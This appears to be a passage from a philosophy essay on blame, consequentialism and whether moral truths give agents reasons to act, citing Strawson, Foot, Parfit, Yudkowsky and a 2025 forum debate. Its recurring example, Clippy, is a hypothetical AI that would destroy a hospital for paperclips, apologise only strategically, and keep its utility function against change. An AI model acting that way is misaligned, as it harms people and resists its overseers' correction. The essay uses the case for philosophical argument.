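One case they discuss is Frank Jackson's example of a doctor with three drugs. One drug would relieve the patient's symptoms. Of the other two, one would cure him and one would kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. Suppose she picks one of those two at random and the patient recovers. Nothing she could have done would have had a better result, yet most of us would blame her. If we score a cure as 10, relief as 8 and death as 0, her random pick had an expected score of only 5, compared with 8 for the safe drug. If "wrongdoer" meant someone whose act had a worse result than some alternative would have had, the word would not apply to her.

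Norcross can accept this judgment, because blaming reckless doctors probably saves more patients than blaming unlucky ones. He suggests that we could first apply the word "blameworthy" to traits that conflict with the central aims of a consequentialist theory, such as a desire to make others suffer or indifference to their suffering, and then extend it to acts that typically come from those traits. We could then defend the practice of calling such acts wrong by comparing its results with those of other practices.

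He avoids relying on intuitions about which blame is fitting because religions, kings and corporations have so strongly influenced what people feel inclined to condemn. This worry is reasonable, since many people once found it fitting to blame a woman for having a child outside marriage. But someone who shares Mason's view can reply that this blame was not fitting, and would not have been even if it had worked very well as a deterrent.

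### The wrong kind of reason

This reply is close to the best-known objection to consequentialist accounts of blame, which comes from P. F. Strawson, who also co-wrote *In Defense of a Dogma*. He was writing about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier events fix everything we do. The philosophers he called optimists thought that praise and blame would still be justified if determinism were true, because they would still regulate behaviour. Pessimists thought that nobody would then deserve blame. *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson 1962) objects to the optimists' view that the usefulness of blame is "not even the right sort" of basis for it.

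He asks us to think about ordinary resentment. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt just as much as if he did it out of contempt. But you will resent him for the contempt in a way that you would not for the accident. Resentment, gratitude and hurt feelings are responses to what an act shows about someone's attitude to you. Excuses such as "he was pushed" or "he didn't realise" can remove resentment because they show that the act did not express ill will, even though the pain is the same.

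Usefulness does not bear on resentment in this way. If somebody offers you £1,000 to resent the clumsy man, you have a reason to wish you resented him, but he has not treated you any worse. Similarly, a bribe to believe that the earth is flat is no evidence that it is. According to *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, the pessimist's complaint is that a consequentialist replaces the question of whether someone deserves blame with the question of whether blaming people in such circumstances generally has good results.

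Strawson also describes the attitude we are left with if we think only about results, which he calls the objective attitude. We take it toward someone when we see him as a subject for treatment, policy or control, as we may with a man who is severely deluded. We can take it toward anybody for a while, sometimes as a refuge from the strains of involvement. But if we took it toward everyone all the time, we would no longer resent or forgive anyone, and Strawson doubts that human beings could live like that.

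This objection is a serious problem for the commenter's claim on the reading that makes it analytic. On that reading, correct blame is simply blame that raises the value, so usefulness makes blame correct and the neighbour can correctly blame the lodger. The objection has much less force if correct blame is blame directed at wrongdoers, because the neighbour has to consider what Tom did and perhaps what attitude he showed. But then it is no longer analytic that correct blame raises the value.

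Philosophers disagree about how strongly Strawson opposed justifying our practice of holding people responsible by its consequences. Stephen Darwall took his point to be that good results are the wrong kind of reason for holding people responsible. Miller (2014), in *"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism*, denies that this was Strawson's point, and some passages support Miller. Strawson puts the remark about the right sort of basis in the pessimist's mouth, and at the end of the lecture he says that we may have good reason to drop a practice if we were wrong about its efficacy. He also accuses the optimists of a "one-eyed utilitarianism", which might mean that they needed to broaden their utilitarianism rather than give it up.

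### Useful because it is not a tool

In *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism*, Victoria McGeer (2014) argues that blame is useful largely because we do not treat it as a means of control. When the neighbour is angry with Tom, she lets him know that he has fallen short of what she expects and that she thinks he can do better. People do not direct this kind of anger at objects such as snowdrifts. Tom may apologise, or he may get indignant and defend himself, but either response shows that he recognises she is judging him by a standard. If things go well, they come to agree on what happened, he makes amends and she forgives him. McGeer calls this scaffolding because such exchanges support and develop people's ability to act morally.

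If Tom found out that the neighbour was not angry, and had calculated that a show of anger would raise the chance of his stopping to 0.7, the show would probably lose much of its effect. He might reasonably feel manipulated. So somebody who wants the benefits of blame has a reason not to think about those benefits whenever she blames someone. McGeer quotes Sidgwick's observation that the end that makes acts right need not always be the one we consciously aim at.

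McGeer compares blame to friendship. Friendships make the world better, but someone who works out the general good before helping a friend is not much of a friend. Still, a good friend needs some way to notice the unusual cases in which he should stop behaving as a friend normally would. McGeer borrows from Philip Pettit the idea of a red light, a feature of the situation that prompts people to think again. You would help a friend move out of his flat without a second thought, but a request to help him move a body would be a red light. When we blame someone, signs that he is delusional or cannot understand what we expect of him can also be red lights.

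Manuel Vargas gives a similar answer in *Building Better Beings* (2013). He thinks our practices of praise and blame are justified if, over time, they make us better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. But a particular act of blame has to follow the rules of the practice, which direct blame at people who have done wrong and could have responded to moral considerations. Similarly, football has a penalty rule because the game is better with it, but a referee should award a penalty because of a foul, not because a goal would make the match more exciting.

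These replies explain why someone who accepts one moral standard might blame people without thinking about the standard's scores. They also suggest that "correctly applied" could mean "in accordance with the rules of a practice that raises the value". I think this is the most sensible reading of the commenter's claim, since it excludes blaming the lodger and allows for the usefulness of blame. But correct blame in this sense will sometimes lower the value, as a correctly awarded penalty sometimes spoils a match. We need evidence to know which practices raise the value, so the claim that correct blame generally does so is not true by virtue of what "moral" means.

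I doubt the replies answer the whole objection, though. Suppose the neighbour knows Tom will become defiant, so the red light goes on and she says nothing. He still seems to have deserved her anger. A consequentialist can say the best practice would direct blame at people like Tom, but he deserved it because he saw her stuck in the snow and did not care, and that would be true even if no practice of blame had ever done any good. A defender of a single standard could accept this by using the standard only to decide whether to express blame, and giving a separate account of who deserves it.

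### Disapproval in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether disapproval changes behaviour, usually with a public-goods game. In a common version, each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing one token costs the giver 0.6 and benefits the other three by 1.2 in total. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens, but a player who keeps all his tokens while the others contribute all theirs ends up with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44. Without sanctions, contributions usually start at around half of the tokens and then decline.

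*Monetary and Nonmonetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism* (Masclet, Noussair, Tucker and Villeval, 2003) reports an experiment in which players, after ten rounds of the ordinary game, saw what the others had contributed and could send each of them up to ten points to show how much they disapproved. In some sessions the points also reduced the recipient's earnings, but in others they didn't affect anyone's money. Contributions at first rose by a similar amount in both kinds of session, but over time they stayed higher where the points cost money.

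This is fairly good evidence that disapproval can raise the value of a standard that scores the players' earnings. The points that carried no money were close to pure blame, and they worked, at least for a while. But the experimenters did not measure how bad people felt when they received the points, so we cannot fill in that column of the neighbour's table.

The players also had to direct their disapproval at the right people, which not everyone does. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had 1,120 people play the game in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. A player could spend one token to take three from another. In some cities, players mostly punished those who had contributed less than they had. In others, they also often punished those who had contributed as much or more, possibly in revenge for earlier punishment. With punishment available, average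 contributions ranged from 18.0 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. Players punished generous players more often in places where the rule of law was weaker and people more readily excused things like tax evasion and fare dodging.

Punishment in this game is also expensive. Each token a player spends on it takes three from the other player, so the group loses four. Since contributing a token raises the group's total earnings by 0.6, the punishment has to produce nearly seven more tokens of contributions to make up for that loss. It may do so in a long game. In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), Gächter, Renner and Sefton found that over 50 rounds, groups who could punish were better off than groups who couldn't, because they cooperated well and seldom needed to punish anyone.

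A much larger experiment suggests that the effect of punishment on earnings depends on the game. Alsobay, Rand, Watts and Almaatouq (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game, such as its length and whether players could talk to each other. They tested 360 combinations with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43 per cent gain to a 44 per cent loss. Whether players could communicate was the best predictor of that effect.

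It is unclear how much these games can tell us about blame. *P.F. Strawson on Punishment and the Hypothesis of Symbolic Retribution* observes that even faithful followers of Strawson prefer to discuss only expressions of blame that are not punishments. Angela Smith, for example, accepts that resentment and reproach belong on a continuum but denies that legal punishment does. If she is right, the fines in the later experiments are weaker evidence about blame than the first team's disapproval points. Still, the commenter's claim was about all correctly applied blame. Punishing people for giving too little is a reasonable model of sanctions directed at wrongdoers, and it can leave everyone poorer.

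### Blaming Clippy

The players who responded to disapproval points evidently cared what the others thought of them. On the commenter's account, nearly everyone on Earth has a pointer to the moral standard, so when we blame a person we usually appeal to something he already accepts. The carter who is ashamed of whipping his horse is an example. Blame may remind him of what he values and help him act on it the next morning.

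Blame alone, by contrast, does not deter Clippy. Suppose it can turn a hospital into 1,000 paperclips. If we tell it, truthfully, that this would be monstrous, it may agree that the act scores very low on the moral standard, but it will go ahead because our saying so does not change the number of paperclips. If we also threaten to melt down 2,000 of its paperclips, and there is a 0.6 chance that we will catch it, then the expected result of going ahead is 1,000 − 0.6 × 2,000 = −200 paperclips, and it will leave the hospital alone. The threat deters it, and the blame adds nothing except perhaps a warning that the threat is serious. If Clippy reduces the chance of being caught to 0.4, the expected result rises to 200 paperclips and it will go ahead.

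We could not expect to talk Clippy into different values, either, for the same reason that a fanatic could not expect to change ours. In the comments on *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, one reader worried about fanatics with armies who pressure others to change their moral beliefs. Another replied that an agent with a utility function has an obvious reason not to change it, since afterwards it would no longer do the things it now values. The same reader imagined a mastermind who threatens to bomb every nation that does not worship the Flying Spaghetti Monster. A rational nation would weigh the consequences and might well start worshipping. Threats can therefore change what a rational agent does without changing its values.

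Another commenter there claimed that you are obliged to be moral as long as you can reason morally, "in the sense that you will be held responsible". Clippy can reason morally, if this only requires working out what the moral standard permits. But nobody will hold it responsible unless they are strong enough to do so. An agent that nobody could punish would have no obligations in this sense, however much harm it did.

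In Strawson's terms, Clippy seems to call for the objective attitude, since we can only restrain it, bargain with it or rebuild it. Human cases are harder. McGeer discusses Robert Harris, a murderer who refused to live by the demands other people made of him. She thinks he is exactly the sort of person we should hold responsible, because this might develop a moral capacity that is barely there. That makes sense if he has some such capacity, but blame would have nothing to develop if his values were as foreign to ours as Clippy's.

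These cases can be difficult to tell apart because a man who shrugs when we blame him may have other values or may be hiding his shame. If he responds to blame with an apology or an indignant defence, that is some evidence that he cares about the standard. An apology is weaker evidence if he knows it will get him off lightly, since even an agent that doesn't care about the standard, such as Clippy, would apologise to get more paperclips.

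## Whether a truth about a standard gives anyone a reason to act

Clippy can agree that turning a hospital into paperclips scores very low on the moral standard and do it anyway. It may still have a reason not to, since people often ignore good reasons. A man with a rotten tooth has a reason to see a dentist, even if he is too frightened to go, because the tooth will hurt more and more if he leaves it. But if all we can tell Clippy is that its plan scores low on a certain function, it is fair to ask why that gives it a reason not to carry it out.

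The same question arises for every standard. Woods (2018), in *The Authority of Formality*, gives the example of tic-tac-toe. If your opponent has two marks in a row and you can't win at once, then by the standard of good play you ought to block the third square. This is about as close to true by definition as a claim about what someone ought to do can be. But if your opponent is a tearful four-year-old, you may have no reason to block it. Chess, etiquette and the function that awards points for cruelty also yield truths about what they require. So even if moral claims are true by definition, that cannot be what makes morality binding.

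The word "ought" does not help to distinguish morality from other standards. On the theory of "ought" that Woods describes as orthodox, the context supplies a standard that ranks possibilities, and you ought to do something if the possibilities in which you do it rank above those in which you don't. There are then as many kinds of "ought" as there are standards.

### Manners and morals

Kant thought that moral requirements, unlike ordinary advice, do not depend on what we want. A man who wants hot coffee should warm the jug, but we take the advice back if he turns out to like his coffee cold. We do not take back "you should not whip that horse" when the driver says its pain doesn't bother him. Kant called the advice a hypothetical imperative and the moral requirement a categorical one.

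The English philosopher Philippa Foot noticed that etiquette passes the same test. Etiquette requires a third-person answer to a third-person invitation, and somebody who thinks the rule silly still breaks it if he scribbles "Can't come, sorry". Most people would say that he may have no reason to follow the rule, but they suppose that moral considerations give everybody a reason to act. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Foot found no support for this contrast. She thought that a man who does something he admits is immoral may be wicked but need not be irrational. She concluded that moral judgments have "no better claim to be categorical imperatives" than statements about etiquette.

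Foot thought that morality seems to have a special force because of how people teach it (Hauptli, *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"*, 2013). She even saw "an element of deception in the official line about morality" (*Volunteers and Conscripts*, 2020). But she did not recommend giving up morality. People could oppose cruelty as volunteers, because they cared about its victims, without believing that reason required them to. She later rejected the comparison with etiquette. Women in Parenthesis' *Philippa Foot Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives article for teachers* (2021) describes her view that morality is a feature of the kind of creatures we are. That might give every human being a reason to be kind, but it would not give Clippy one.

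Foot's example shows that a rule can apply to people regardless of what they want and still not settle what they should do. McPherson (2017), in *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, therefore distinguishes generic norms (which others call "formal"), such as those of chess, from authoritative ones. He asks us to imagine concluding that you morally ought to stay and help, but prudentially ought to take the money and run. Torn, you ask what you ought to do. You already know the moral and prudential answers, so you must be using "ought" in another sense, in which an answer would settle the matter rather than add another consideration.

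Some philosophers deny that there is an authoritative "ought". On their view, morality has moral authority, prudence has prudential authority, and there is no further question about authority. McPherson replies that this makes your question empty, although people do agonise over questions like it. Their agonising is some evidence that we have the concept of an authoritative "ought", but it doesn't show that anything fits the concept, since people have also agonised over whether they were bewitched.

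Woods thinks that contrasting morality with everything else overlooks standards that aren't moral but still give us reasons to act. We criticise people for being rude and regard good manners as giving us reasons, but nobody cares about breaches of "schmetiquette", a made-up set of rules that differs slightly from etiquette. Woods explains this difference by saying that we treat etiquette as a guide to what to do, which puts it "in force" for us and gives us some reason to respect it. Dorsey (2025), in *Doing What's Done*, similarly holds that a social convention can give us reasons that don't have to depend on morality. For example, applauding a solo in the middle of a performance may be polite at a jazz concert but rude at a classical one, and that is reason enough to clap only at the jazz concert.

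Woods's explanation is useful to defenders of a single moral standard. The carter who is ashamed of whipping his horse treats the moral standard as a guide, so he has a reason to follow it. He has no such reason to follow schmorality, a slightly different set of rules that nobody follows. But his reason comes from his relationship to the standard, not from moral truths being true by definition, because truths about schmorality's verdicts are also true by definition. Since Clippy has never treated the moral standard as a guide, Woods's explanation doesn't show that Clippy has a reason to spare the hospital.

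### What a definition leaves out

Derek Parfit thought that no descriptive definition could capture what makes a fact normative, in the sense of being about what we have reason to do, believe or feel. In *On What Matters* (2011), he distinguished two senses of "normative". In the rule-implying sense, etiquette and chess are normative because they distinguish correct from incorrect behaviour. In the reason-implying sense, a fact is normative only if it implies that somebody has a reason.

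Suppose your hotel is on fire, you can survive only by jumping into a canal, and somebody tells you that you should jump. If this meant only that jumping would best fulfil your desires, or that it scored highest on function M, Parfit would say you had learned a fact about jumping that might give you a reason to jump, but not the fact that you have a reason. He thought the two kinds of fact were too different to be identical, just as a river could not turn out to be a sonnet.

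Parfit's argument goes further than Moore's open question, because it does not rely on our being able to doubt the definition. But it assumes that we share his sense of which things are too different to be identical, and someone who thinks that having a reason just is a relation between an act and a function will not. Parfit even suspected that philosophers who disagreed with him about normativity meant something else by the word, a suggestion that *Defining Normativity* (Finlay 2019) examines. If Parfit was right, he and the naturalists were using the same word for different things, much as Yudkowsky's humans and Babyeaters do.

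A narrower version of the argument does not need the claim about kinds of fact. In *Ethics, Fitting Attitudes, and Practical Reason*, Nye (2009) considers the inference from "going to the store will be painful" to "I have some reason not to go". The inference is good, but it needs the premise that I have reason to avoid pain, which Nye says is not a logical or analytic truth. If even pain does not analytically imply a reason, a low score on M can hardly do so. A defender could define "reason" so that low scores do imply reasons, but would then have to explain why anyone should care about "reasons" in that sense.

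R. M. Hare agreed that descriptive definitions leave something out, but he thought they omit a word's use in commending and prescribing, not a further fact. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he argued that if "a good strawberry" meant a sweet, juicy, firm one, we could not commend strawberries for being sweet, juicy and firm, because we would only be saying that sweet, juicy, firm strawberries are sweet, juicy and firm. Similarly, if "right" meant "scores highest on M", we could not use the word to recommend M. For Hare, calling an act right prescribes it. On this view, an alien that correctly reports which murders the moral standard forbids, and goes on murdering, is using "wrong" as if in inverted commas, to mean what human beings call wrong.

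Allan Gibbard developed a related view in *Thinking How to Live* (2003). On this view, when Sherlock Holmes concludes that packing is the thing to do, he is deciding to pack. Agreeing with him is in effect planning to pack if we are ever in his position. This would explain why a moral judgment tends to move the person who makes it. In Nye's example, learning that a jacket is cotton may lead you to buy it if you want a cotton jacket, but judging that you have reason to buy it can move you without a separate desire to do whatever you have reason to do. Nye accepts that such a judgment can fail to move someone, as when a person who thinks she should get up stays in bed.

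Moral sentences do not work much like commands, however. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Debate*, points out that we can ask whether abortion is wrong, or say that if murder is wrong then so is abortion, whereas "if shut the door, then shut the window" makes no sense. Philosophers such as Gibbard have worked hard to explain such sentences, and how well they have succeeded is still disputed. Even if they have succeeded, their theory explains what we are doing when we say that Clippy has a reason to spare the hospital, but it gives us nothing to say to Clippy that Yudkowsky could not also say.

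Will Sawin made a simpler case on LessWrong in *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* (2011). Muehlhauser had written that a claim with "ought" in it is about either the world of what is or the world of what is not, and that he loses interest in the second case. Sawin replied that Muehlhauser was presumably interested in deciding what to do. Suppose he puts his reasoning into words: "There is a child on the track. This button will probably save her. So I ought to press it." It would be odd to lose interest at the last step. That step also doesn't seem to mean "I think I ought to press it" or "I would think so if I were cleverer". Sawin concluded that such statements do not reduce, by definition, to statements about the physical world.

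Yudkowsky could accept this conclusion, because he thinks that moral truths are logical, not physical. But Sawin's example is a problem for him too. A reasoner could get as far as "Pressing scores 8 on M and not pressing scores 2" and still have to take the last step, which is to conclude something about what to do. As Gibbard would say, that last step might be a decision we express as a statement, so the example does not show that it reports a special kind of fact.

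### The gladiator and the murderer

Richard Joyce thinks that moral language implies a special authority, and that nothing has it. In *The Myth of Morality* (2001), he imagines a gladiator named Celadus. The rules of combat forbid throwing sand in an opponent's eyes, so as a gladiator Celadus ought not to do it. But he never wanted to be a gladiator, and if throwing sand would save his life, he has no real reason to obey. Joyce uses the term "institutional reasons" for reasons that exist only within such a system of rules.

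If a murderer says he does not share our aims and never agreed to follow moral rules, we still think he had a reason not to kill. Joyce holds that a system of rules is a morality only if it is supposed to give people reasons to act whatever their aims. Since he also thinks that nobody has reasons independent of their own desires and concerns, he concludes that moral claims are untrue, like claims about witches.

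Bentham's Bulldog finds it absurd to deny that some reasons don't depend on desires. In one example, a man wants to eat a car even though he knows it will be agonising and he will get nothing out of it. If reasons depend on desires, he has no reason to stop. The example is effective, but it works best for a person's own pain. Bentham's Bulldog then argues that if I have a reason to prevent my suffering, then suffering is bad, which gives me a moral reason to prevent it. Joyce could reject this step, since my reason to go to the dentist does not obviously give you a reason to pay for my treatment.

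Defenders of a fixed standard usually agree with Joyce that Clippy has no reason to be moral, but deny that the word "moral" implies that it has one. Perhaps we could drop the claim that morality has authority over every agent and still keep morality, as physicists kept the concept of the atom after learning that atoms can be split.

Whether we could depends on how much of our use of moral language would survive. Somebody who cares about horses would still want a word for what the carter does, and could still teach children not to do it. But when we tell a cruel stranger that he is doing wrong, we partly mean that he, too, has a reason to stop. Joyce himself suggested that we might keep moral talk as a useful fiction, which in practice would look rather like the defender's proposal.

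### "Is it really better?"

Yudkowsky answers the whole objection the same way he answers people who ask whether saving lives is *really* better than making paperclips. He argues in *By Which It May Be Judged* that "really better" must itself stand for some ordering. Similarly, he says it is a logical fact that we are justified in keeping our sense of what is better, because that is the output of the function that "justified" refers to.

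The reply works against a sceptic who concludes that nothing is better than anything else merely because every verdict depends on some standard. This is like asking whether a man is tall without comparing him to anyone, and concluding from the lack of an answer that nobody has any height.

However, Clippy can defend itself in the same way. Its utility function ranks paperclips above lives, and no doubt also ranks keeping that function above replacing it with ours. The philosopher Sharon Street has argued that no standard independent of everybody's attitudes determines which of two communities has the better sense of "good". *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* reports that Timothy Williamson responds by asking why this should stop both communities from stating mind-independent truths. Williamson's point helps Yudkowsky show that moral claims can be objectively true. But if both communities'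 claims are true, their truth cannot give us a reason to act on one set rather than the other.

The claim that "really better" stands for an ordering also does less work than it seems to. McPherson's example of the money shows why. Suppose that staying to help scores 10 on morality and 2 on prudence, and running scores 3 and 9. (This assumes that we can put the two standards on one scale.) If we give morality a weight of *w* and prudence a weight of 1 − *w*, the combined scores are:

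- Staying: 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 8*w*
- Running: 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*

Staying is better if *w* is above one half. When *w* is 0.6, staying scores 6.8 and the alternative scores 5.4. When *w* is 0.4, the scores are 5.2 and 6.6. Each weight defines a standard, and arithmetic determines which option is better by that standard. But when you ask what you ought to do, you want to know which weight to use, and you can't learn that from any of these truths.

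Yudkowsky would say that "ought" already refers to one of these orderings, though you may not know which. But Parfit could accept that the answer is an ordering, because he thinks we have more reason to do some things than others, which ranks our possible acts. He denies only that a definition in terms of life, happiness and so on tells us what it is for one act to be ranked above another. So this reply to Parfit restates the view he rejects.

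Woods gives a reason to think that the "should" in "Morality favours it, but should I do it?" does not refer to another standard. We can ask the same question after adding prudence and any number of other standards, and each time we want to know what we have most reason to do. If this were just another standard, called "practicality", we could sensibly ask why we should be practical. But it seems to make no sense to ask why we should do what we have most reason to do.

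McPherson tries to explain this "ought" by the norms of an activity he calls non-arbitrary selection. Anyone who tries to choose non-arbitrarily is subject to these norms, just as anyone who plays chess is subject to its rules. Yudkowsky also calls Clippy's choice arbitrary, but only as judged by a function that Clippy does not compute. McPherson's norms would apply to Clippy only if it were trying to choose non-arbitrarily, and even then we would need to show that they favour hospitals over paperclips.

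Perhaps Yudkowsky never needed to show that truths about the standard are reasons. He remarks that the feeling of rightness is about life, consciousness and other such things, not about logical functions, which nobody had heard of when the feeling evolved. On this view, you should press the button because a child will probably die if you don't. That her death scores low on V₀ is not an additional reason, and someone who needed it would be like a husband who visits his wife in hospital because it is what husbands do. This seems the best version of Yudkowsky's position. It accounts for the reasons of people who care about the child, and does not claim to offer any to people who don't.

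### Caring about the fixed points

The view that some moral truths are conceptual truths raises a similar question, which David Killoren asked in *Why Care About Moral Fixed Points?* (2016). Cuneo and Shafer-Landau hold that it is part of the concept *wrong* that it applies to torturing children for fun. They call truths of this kind moral fixed points. Killoren argued that if they are right, the fixed points give us no reason to care about morality and so are normatively irrelevant. He found this so hard to believe that he counted it against their proposal.

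Kyriacou (2019), in *Moral Fixed Points, Rationality and the 'Why Be Moral?' Question*, replies that if the fixed points exist, they are necessarily relevant to rational agents. He attributes their seeming irrelevance to failures of rational agency. A torturer who sees that what he does is wrong but doesn't care would then be like someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to believe its conclusion.

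The strength of this reply depends on what "rational" means. If being rational means reasoning consistently and choosing effective means to one's ends, Clippy may be as rational as anyone and still find the fixed points irrelevant. If it also means responding to moral reasons, Clippy is irrational only by definition, and we can repeat Killoren's question by asking why Clippy should care about being rational in this sense. Kyriacou needs an account of rationality that Clippy has reason to care about and that also rules out torture. He argues from within the framework of the fixed points, so someone who doubts that framework may not accept that he has such an account.

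### The forum debate

This problem came up in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2025. Bentham's Bulldog opened the debate on 24 June by arguing that morality is objective. Richard Chappell agreed, because he thought some goals, such as promoting happiness, are more rationally warranted than others. Lance Bush said that this sounded to him like calling somebody's birthday more rationally warranted. Peter Wildeford asked what standard Chappell was using. He said that "Is X wrong?" has an objective answer only once we specify a standard, as in "Is X wrong according to utilitarianism?"

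On 26 June, Chappell objected that Wildeford had "replaced all the important moral questions with trivial logical ones", such as whether P, Q and R together imply P. Someone may know exactly what Nazism and liberalism each imply and still ask which is better justified. They may also know which moral theory they accept and wonder whether to hedge in case it is wrong.

Wildeford answered the next day that the questions remain substantive once we frame them properly. We can ask which political view is more consistent, explains more or fits our considered judgments better, instead of which is better justified. The same applies to whether it would be good for you to plug into an "experience machine", which would give you a lifetime of pleasant illusions. We can ask whether plugging in would satisfy your actual values, promote your flourishing or give you what an idealised version of you would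 want.

Wildeford is right that such questions need not be trivial. Nobody can see at a glance that 54,173,879 is not prime, and working out what an idealised version of yourself would want is probably much harder. But his list of replacements supports Chappell's more important point. A lonely man who values only pleasant experiences might satisfy his actual values by plugging in and yet fail to flourish. To find out whether plugging in would be good for him, he needs to know which of Wildeford's questions to ask, and answering all of them would not tell him which one that is.

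Chappell also argued that beliefs raise the same problem as goals. Every emerald we have seen is green, but each is also "grue", meaning here that it is green if discovered before 2030 and blue otherwise. It is reasonable to expect emeralds discovered in 2031 to be green, even if they turn out to be blue. Wanting true beliefs does not explain why, because people who expect grue emeralds want true beliefs too. So if standards for belief can be correct without reference to a further standard, perhaps standards for action can be too. Wildeford called this "a highly effective reply" and accepted that what is reasonable to believe is also relative to a goal, though one that nearly everybody shares.

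Chappell thought the most important disagreement was over which standards are really warranted. On 30 June Wildeford asked, "Really warranted by what?", which is close to Yudkowsky's question about "really". Chappell did not name anything that does the warranting, but he could reply that some standard has to be warranted without a further one to warrant it, or else no belief is reasonable, including Wildeford's. Wildeford thought standards for belief were special because nobody can argue about anything without relying on them, whereas we can easily describe people with very different moral standards. That explains why he and Chappell could have the argument, but a standard we cannot avoid using may still be a bad one.
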